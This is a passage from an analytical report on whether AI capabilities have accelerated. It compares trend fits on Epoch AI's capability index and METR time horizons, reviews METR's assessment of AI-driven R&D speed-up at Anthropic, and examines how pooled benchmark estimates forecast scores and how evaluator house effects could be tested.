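Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested more shapes, eight in all. Three were a straight line, a line with an optional bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.) The other five were smooth curves, ranging from one slightly faster than a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

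Epoch AI fitted each curve shape to the early data, measured its errors on later AI models, then added the next observation and repeated the test. The main measure was the average error over the following six months. This is a stricter test than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve that fits the noise will predict badly.

| Measure | Evidence of a speed-up |
|---|---|
| ECI | Strong |
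| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Strong |
| Index of several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| Index from WeirdML | None |

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning AI models did best across the three measures that sped up. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, several smooth accelerating curves also did well, so the data can't determine the exact shape of the trend. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, because by 2026 it was widely known that reasoning models had been an important change.

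Epoch AI cautions that "reasoning" covers several changes that happened at about the same time. Developers used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and AI models used more computing power when answering. The trend can't show how much each change contributed.

In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the comparison with newer ECI data. The frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. When OpenAI released o1-mini, the first model on the reasoning line, that line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The table compares the main ECI results.

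| Analysis | Slower rate, points a year | Faster rate, points a year | Ratio | What separates the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, converted | 8.4 | 16.4 | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2 | Type of AI model |

### The flat year after GPT-4

The slower rate in the September analysis depends heavily on GPT-4. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the first AI model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. Without GPT-4, a line through the other nine non-reasoning AI models rises by 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and the line for reasoning models is only 1.3 times as steep.

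There is no good reason to leave GPT-4 out, since it was the leading AI model of its time. But its interval is wide, so its true score could be lower. Epoch AI puts the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9. If the March version had the same score and nothing else changed, the non-reasoning rate would be 8.3 points a year and the ratio would be 1.7.

The nine later AI models also show that non-reasoning AI improved quickly during 2024, which fits the bend in April 2024, five months before o1-mini was released. Reasoning models may explain the jump and much of the later progress, but not a speed-up that began before their release.

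Progress may also have been fast before GPT-4. In the longer dataset that Epoch AI used, the frontier rose by 22 points in the 15 months from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-4. It then rose by less than one point in the following year. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, so the early rate is very uncertain. Still, the data could fit a pattern of fast progress, a pause, and fast progress again. A line with one bend averages the early rise and the pause into a single slow rate.

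The online post *METR Time Horizons* describes a similar pattern in the length of tasks that AI models complete 80% of the time: stagnation after GPT-4, rapid gains from reinforcement learning, and a return to the earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. If that is right, some of the speed-up in 2024 was a recovery from an unusually slow year.

### Whether the benchmarks caused the bend

The bend could also come from the tests. Lewis argued that many benchmarks from 2024 onwards suited reasoning models, and the mix of benchmarks can change an index's slope even if no skill improves faster. Errors in linking, which converts gains on newer tests into the units of older ones, could also change the slope. If an error nearly doubled the newer gains, steady progress of 8 points a year would look like an increase to 15 points a year.

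The usual reply is that METR's time horizons show a similar change. These are measured in human working time, so they don't depend on the ECI's estimates of difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the time horizon's doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four during 2024, which would be a 1.75-fold speed-up. Epoch AI's separate analysis found a 1.4-fold speed-up in October 2024.

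This makes it less likely that the ECI's linking method created the whole bend. However, the dates match only loosely, since the 90% interval for the ECI's bend ends in August 2024 and the time horizons bend in October 2024, although that date is uncertain too. The two measures also share some evidence, because METR's tasks are among the benchmarks that link older AI models to newer ones in Epoch AI's data.

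They could also share a cause. If developers began to train heavily on programming and mathematics in 2024 while progress in other areas continued as before, time horizons and the ECI would both rise faster, because many of METR's tasks involve software and the ECI contains many coding and mathematics tests. That improvement would be real, but it would not show that AI progress in general had sped up. Better harnesses could also make both measures rise faster, in which case some of the apparent improvement would come from the software around the AI models.

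Epoch AI acknowledges that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, which makes the subjects well suited to reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to grade.

A shift from one subject to another can't explain the speed-up in the mathematics index. But the index combines easier and much harder tests, so an error in the estimated difference in difficulty between them could contribute. WeirdML is evidence against a speed-up, since a straight line fits its results best. It gives AI models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could be hard to detect.

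Taken together, these results support a real speed-up in mathematics and programming more strongly than a general one.

Pretraining loss, which measures how well an AI model can compress text after the first stage of training, provides a way to check the trend without benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve for the first time. But as Kaplan notes, this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later, so it would miss many of the gains that analysts credit to reasoning models. Even if the loss curve was steady through 2024, the capabilities of the finished AI models could have improved faster.

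### Anthropic's search for a second speed-up

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to watch for a more recent speed-up. Its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the change.

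According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic fits two connected lines to its index over time and takes the ratio of their slopes. The same notes say that Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because few scores link Anthropic's internal tests to the public ones. Outsiders can't easily check the fit, because Anthropic publishes the values only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* therefore uses values read off the image.

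A single strong AI model, such as Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, is hard to interpret. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's figures. Eight earlier Anthropic models gave a trend of 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend line, or about five months ahead. That could be the start of a steeper trend or a single jump.

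Claude Opus 4.7 came next and was only 1.0 point above the old trend, which Anthropic considered within the margin of error. But it was weaker than Mythos Preview, which had suggested a speed-up, so the running maximum left it out and it didn't directly affect the ratio of slopes. A running maximum is reasonable for measuring the best AI available, but it makes a one-time jump harder to distinguish from a lasting change.

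In a public document from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, still says that internal measures don't show a sustained twofold speed-up due to AI. METR was less sure about the August judgement, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's AI models had already crossed the twofold threshold in July.

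### METR's assessment

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

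Anthropic's index gave a speed-up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any speed-up, to 2.9. The choice of analysis therefore matters at least as much as the uncertainty within the main fit.

The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal ones make a steeper trend more convincing. Analysts who include internal models need to date all models the same way. Plotting older models at their public release but new ones when staff first used them would place the recent points too early and make the trend look too steep.

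When METR included AI models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its AI models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Another possibility is that Anthropic did speed up more than its rivals.

Epoch AI's public values can give a similar figure. A line through the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, rises by 12.7 points a year. A line from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5 rises by 18.3 points a year, about 1.4 times as fast. But each line has only seven models, and no model beat Claude Fable 5 in the two months after its release. Including those months lowers the frontier's average gain since GPT-5 Pro to 14.4 points a year. The size of any recent speed-up is therefore very uncertain from the public data, because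 the 18.3 figure excludes the two months without a record and the 14.4 figure includes them but ends before the next record.

METR had other evidence, but outsiders can't assess most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

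A steeper capability curve doesn't show what caused the change, so METR had to judge the cause separately. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI's help with research, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

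Four days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said that its newest AI model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet its threshold on its own, although it called that conclusion uncertain. The next day, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future AI models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

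## Do pooled estimates forecast better?

Because an AI model's latent capability can't be observed, we can test an estimate of it only by checking the scores it predicts. A pooled estimate is worth its complexity only if it predicts better than a simpler method, and which simpler method to compare it with depends on the task.

| Task | What the forecaster knows | Simple rival |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing score | Many of the AI model's other scores | Its scores on the most similar benchmarks |
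| Predict a new AI model's scores | A few early results | The scores of the most similar older AI model |
| Predict the future frontier | Scores of AI models released so far | No change, or a curve through one benchmark's scores |

Filling in a missing score is usually the easiest task, because the test already has scores from weaker and stronger AI models. Predicting the frontier also requires an assumption about how fast progress will be, so a method that estimates missing scores accurately may still forecast poorly.

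### Filling in missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentages to log-odds and puts the benchmarks on a common scale. In the notation used here, its prediction amounts to

$$\text{log-odds of the score} = \mu_b + s_b\,(C_m + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2})$$

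where $\mu_b$ is the benchmark's average log-odds and $s_b$ is their standard deviation. Without the last two terms, this is the ECI's equation with a slope of $s_b$ and a difficulty of $-\mu_b/s_b$. The last two terms let an AI model do better or worse on particular kinds of benchmark than its general level implies.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each AI model's scores at random and predicted them by pooling, with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. A simpler method, which predicted each score from up to seven closely related benchmarks, had the same median error but could predict only 84% of the hidden scores. Those were probably the easier ones to predict, so pooling may have a small advantage in accuracy as well as in coverage.

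GPT-5.5's forecasts were also competitive. Given the results of five similar AI models, it had a median error of 4.7 points when the prompt hid the model and benchmark names, and 3.5 points when the prompt included them. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 recall published scores, so the lower error may not reflect forecasting skill alone.

The results also give modest evidence for an S-shaped curve, which had roughly tied with a straight line in the 2025 fit. In a validation test, the same method had a median error of 5.2 points when it worked in log-odds and 5.9 when it worked in percentages. A slightly different S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, gave 5.3, so the test doesn't favour the logistic curve in particular.

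To find out how many capabilities they needed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the number of factors in a simpler method and found that two predicted best. In four blocks of the table with no missing scores, one factor explained 78% to 90% of the variation, and two explained 91% to 98%. The main factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates coding and long documents from web search and competition mathematics.

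The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions were off by more than that. Predictions were more accurate when the benchmark and the AI model each had many scores and the table included a closely related benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a separate method to recognise reliable predictions in advance. The 20% that it rated most reliable had a median error of 1.8 points, so an evaluator could skip those tests and run the ones with doubtful predictions.

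### Predicting new AI models

Hiding scores at random makes prediction easier, because the table may still contain close relatives of the AI model being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore removed the newest 17 AI models, then predicted each one's remaining scores from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. Predictions in log-odds were still best with two factors, but predictions in percentages were about equally good with one, two or three. This weakens the case for a second factor for new AI models. Forecasters also usually have far fewer than two thirds of a model's scores on the day it is released.

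In a test closer to that situation, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 AI models released from early 2025 through November, when GPT-5.1 came out. For each model, they used only older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. The median error was 9.2 points with 1 of the new model's scores, 4.8 with 5 and 2.6 with 10.

However, these figures count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If an AI model has 25 scores and ten are revealed, 40% of the errors are zero by definition. Only about one in six of the real predictions then has an error below the reported median. If the errors follow a bell curve, revealing ten scores would lower the reported median from 9.2 to about 3.0 even if the predictions didn't improve. With 40 scores per model, it would fall only to about 6.0, so some of the improvement is probably real. The median error on the hidden scores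 alone would show how much of the improvement is real.

Comparisons with recent AI models are especially useful for these predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted results for the newest third of their models from three scores each, comparing them with either the oldest third or the middle third. The middle third gave significantly better predictions. This fits the earlier finding that long chains of weak links between old and new models add error.

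### Old scores and new questions

A good forecast may also need to allow for changes in the questions. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open AI models on 12 datasets of dated material, such as patents, court cases and medical papers, and predicted how each model would do on the next month's or year's questions. Predicting the performance of a new model or the frontier is a different task, but the study shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses by averaging over old data.

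Suppose an AI model scores 70%, 66%, 62% and 58% on questions from four successive years, and then 55% on the fifth year's. Using the average of the first four scores to forecast the fifth gives 64%, which is 9 points too high. Using the fourth score gives 58%, which is 3 points too high, and extending a straight line through all four gives 54%, which is 1 point too low.

The real results followed a similar pattern. Using the latest score instead of the historical average reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. All five methods that modelled the trend had even lower errors on monthly forecasts. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, using the latest monthly score reduced the error by 45%.

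GPT-5.6 Sol did better on recent questions than on older ones in a dataset about the news, but worse in a dataset about scientific citations. A single score for either dataset would not have shown this difference.

This challenges the assumption that a benchmark's difficulty stays constant when its questions come from different periods. It isn't evidence against the ECI, because a historical average has no terms for difficulty or capability. An analyst could avoid this assumption by treating each period's questions as a new item, as Zhang and colleagues do with revised benchmarks.

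Better predictions of scores don't always help in choosing the best AI model. In the monthly tests, the latest score predicted the next one better than the historical average did, but it was no better at identifying the best model. Thomas and colleagues explain that much of the improvement came from correcting errors shared by all the models. For example, if harder questions lower every model's score by five points next month, a forecaster who misses the change will still rank the models correctly despite getting every score wrong.

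### From capability to time horizons

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability estimates could predict something outside the benchmark table, METR's time horizon. They fitted a line to about 60% of the AI models for which METR had published time horizons, and used the rest to check it. The result was

$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

Pooled capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (an $R^2$ of 0.85). For comparison, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to predict it from a single benchmark, repeating this for each of the 18 benchmarks with enough data. The median benchmark explained 62%. GPQA Diamond explained 75%, and FrontierMath explained 97%, but with only about ten AI models. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were worse than guessing the average time horizon.

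The pooled estimate therefore did better than a typical benchmark, although six benchmarks, each with at most 13 AI models, had higher figures. But the AI models used for the check were selected at random, so the line had been fitted to others from the same period. Capability and time horizons have also risen steadily, so a line based only on release dates might do nearly as well. Ho and colleagues' comparison with single benchmarks can't rule this out.

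Two later AI models provide a rough check. Lewis cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Converting their current ECI values to the 2025 scale gives predictions of about 180 and 390 minutes. The equation predicted 2.2-fold growth between the two models, fairly close to the actual 2.5-fold, but both time horizon predictions were too low by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. One reason may be that METR's tasks are mostly about software, where Claude models tend to do better than their general ECI implies.

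Small errors in capability become large errors in time horizons. Ho and colleagues forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, and a time horizon of 17 weeks. The equation gives different figures:

| Capability in October 2028 | Time horizon in hours | In weeks of 168 hours | In working weeks of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (GPT-5's 2.65 plus three years at 0.55) | 1,330 | 8 | 33 |
| 4.4 (the published forecast) | 1,920 | 11 | 48 |
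| 4.5 | 2,780 | 17 | 70 |

The published forecast of 17 weeks corresponds to a capability of 4.5, so rounding or a slightly different starting point could explain the discrepancy. A difference of 0.1 units is about two months of progress, but it changes the forecast by 45%. The ends of the published interval, 2.6 and 30 weeks, correspond to annual gains of 0.45 and 0.67 units from GPT-5's level. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about the rate of progress but not about the equation that converts capability into time, so the true uncertainty is larger.

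### A backtest from September 2024

Ho and colleagues also found that a forecast from their trend line at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year. They chose that date because it was just before the first reasoning models came out, which makes it an especially hard test for a straight line. Every AI model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

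The accuracy of such a forecast depends heavily on where the line starts. Epoch AI's September 2026 values include five record-setting AI models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. A line through them rises only 2.3 ECI points a year and predicts a frontier of 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but GPT-5's value is 150. Forecasting no change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 would have been almost as accurate.

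Starting the line 18 days earlier, with Meta's LLaMA-65B at 109.7, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and the forecast to 140. That forecast would have been better, but its starting point is harder to defend, because LLaMA-65B is a poor guide to the frontier of early 2023 and Epoch AI considers GPT-4 the first genuine frontier model in the data.

Both calculations use capability values from 2026, which gives them some hindsight. A strict backtest would also re-estimate every capability and difficulty from scores published by September 2024, using only the benchmarks an analyst would have chosen then, since later results show which ones turned out to be useful. Hindsight can also affect the choice of curve, such as the use of separate lines for reasoning models, which did best in Epoch AI's comparison of eight shapes.

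### Checking the 2025 forecast

Ho and colleagues published their rate before the AI models of 2026 came out, so those models provide a real test. On the ECI's scale, 0.55 units is about 13 points. GPT-5 was at 150 on 7 August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 came out 306 days later, on 9 June 2026. The forecast for that day is

$$150 + 13.1 \times \frac{306}{365} = 161.0$$

Epoch AI's September values put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The forecast was 1.5 points too low, which is about six weeks of progress. The 95% interval for the rate gives a forecast range of 159.0 to 163.4, which includes 162.5. The table compares this forecast with some alternatives.

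| Forecast from GPT-5 | Points a year | Frontier on 9 June 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 150.0 | −12.5 |
| Ho and colleagues' rate before April 2024 | 8.4 | 157.0 | −5.4 |
| Their single trend | 13.1 | 161.0 | −1.5 |
| Their rate after April 2024 | 16.4 | 163.7 | +1.3 |

The single trend forecast much better than assuming no change or a return to the slower rate. But it did no better than the faster rate, and Claude Fable 5's interval includes both forecasts. The check supports continued fast progress but doesn't show whether 13 or 16 points a year is the better estimate.

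The forecast's error also depends on the date chosen, because the forecast rises every day while the frontier stays flat until an AI model sets a new record. By 1 September 2026, the single trend had reached 164.0, but Claude Fable 5 still held the record at 162.5. In twelve weeks, the forecast had gone from 1.5 points too low to 1.5 points too high.

Epoch AI also refitted the index between the forecast and the check, using more scores and a new statistical method. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. Their September scores are 162.5 and 161.7. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1. The forecast almost exactly matched Claude Fable 5's original score. Refitting can therefore change a leading AI model's score by as much as the error that the check is meant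 to measure.

Epoch AI's September trend forecasts a value of 168.8 for a record-setting AI model released on 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165.2 to 175.0. The interval allows for both the scatter of AI models around the trend line and uncertainty about the line itself. Ho and colleagues' rate would give 167.3 for the same date. The Epoch AI forecast uses no data from GPT-6 Astra or later AI models, so their values will be a fair test of it.

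One new record is unlikely to provide much evidence, because the forecast interval is ten points wide, or about eight months of progress. The forecast also applies only to an AI model that sets a record. A year without a new record would be strong evidence of a slowdown, but the forecast wouldn't count as wrong. A second forecast, for the highest ECI value on a fixed date, would cover that possibility.

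A capability forecast can also predict scores on particular benchmarks. For example, an AI model with a capability of 161 should score about 78% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI. A simpler method is to fit an S-shaped curve to a benchmark's past scores. Pooling should help most when a benchmark has too few scores to fit such a curve. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may be better when it has many, because a benchmark can depend on skills that improve faster or slower than general capability.

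### What evaluator terms could add

None of these forecasts includes a house effect. BenchPress did well without one, but its test can't show whether house effects matter, because so many of its scores come from each AI model's own developer. The paper gives two conflicting figures for that share, one about half and the other a clear majority. Where several sources reported the same result, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prioritized the developer's announcement.

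Suppose again that a developer's tests read 3 capability points high, so the developer gets 69% where an independent evaluator gets 62%. A fit without house effects would predict 69%. If the hidden score also comes from the developer, the prediction looks right because both share the same bias. The error of 7 percentage points would show up only in a comparison with an independent score.

How much evaluator terms would improve such predictions depends on the size of the house effects. Suppose the other errors in a prediction are typically 4 capability points and are unrelated to the house effect. If house effects are typically 1 point, the total error is

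$$\sqrt{4^2 + 1^2} = 4.1$$

and removing the house effects completely would reduce it by only 3%. If they are typically 3 points, the total error is 5 and removing them would reduce it by 20%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the analyst has to estimate the house effects from limited data.

Evaluator terms could affect the intervals more. If the typical error is 5 points but the fit uses 4, its 90% intervals will contain only 81% of the results.

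The effect on the frontier's trend would probably be smaller. Claude Fable 5 is only 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, so a slight difference in bias could reverse their order. But over a year, an error of that size would change the measured rate of progress by less than a point.

### A direct test of house effects

A direct test would fit the same scores with and without house effects, make predictions from past dates, and compare those predictions with later independent results. The analyst might choose four dates, such as the start and middle of 2025 and 2026. Each fit would use only the scores published by its date, without later corrections. For example, a fit dated January 2026 would use the original FrontierMath scores, because Epoch AI didn't correct the benchmark until June.

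The test needs three fits:

- one with no evaluator terms;
- one with a house effect for each evaluator and an extra term for developers testing their own AI models;
- one with no evaluator terms that uses only independent scores.

An important alternative is to leave out developers' scores. This may work better than estimating their bias if the bias is large, but it would waste useful data if the bias is small.

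Each fit would predict results that independent evaluators published over the next six months. Those evaluators should test AI models on a fixed list of benchmarks and publish every result, to prevent selective reporting. Some predictions would cover existing AI models' missing benchmark scores. Others would use a new AI model's launch scores to predict its independent results, and the extra term for developers should help most with these. For AI models that didn't yet exist, each fit would combine its capability trend with its estimated benchmark difficulties to predict the best independent score on a given date. Predicting scores avoids comparing one capability estimate with another.

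The main results would be the average error in percentage points and the share of scores inside the 90% intervals. The analyst should also report how wide the intervals are, since they could contain 90% of the scores only because they are needlessly wide.

The precision of measured coverage depends more on the number of AI models than on the number of scores. With 100 independent predictions, the measured coverage would have a standard error of 3 points, enough to distinguish 81% from 90%. Suppose instead that the 100 scores come from ten AI models, and that falling inside the prediction interval has a correlation of 0.5 between scores for the same model. The scores then provide about as much information as 18 independent predictions, and the standard error rises to 7 points. The analyst should therefore resample whole AI models, or whole developers, when estimating the uncertainty.

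Some of the data already exist. The August 2026 version of Zeng and Papailiopoulos' table has 8,713 main scores and another 2,756 alternative scores from other sources. These alternatives could supply some of the overlap between evaluators that earlier collections discarded. An analyst would still need to remove copied scores and find out when each score first appeared.

The fit with evaluator terms would have to predict results for unseen AI models better than both other fits to show that the terms are useful. As a further check, the analyst could shuffle the evaluators' names and refit. If the shuffled version predicted just as well, the improvement would have come from the more flexible equation rather than from real differences between evaluators.
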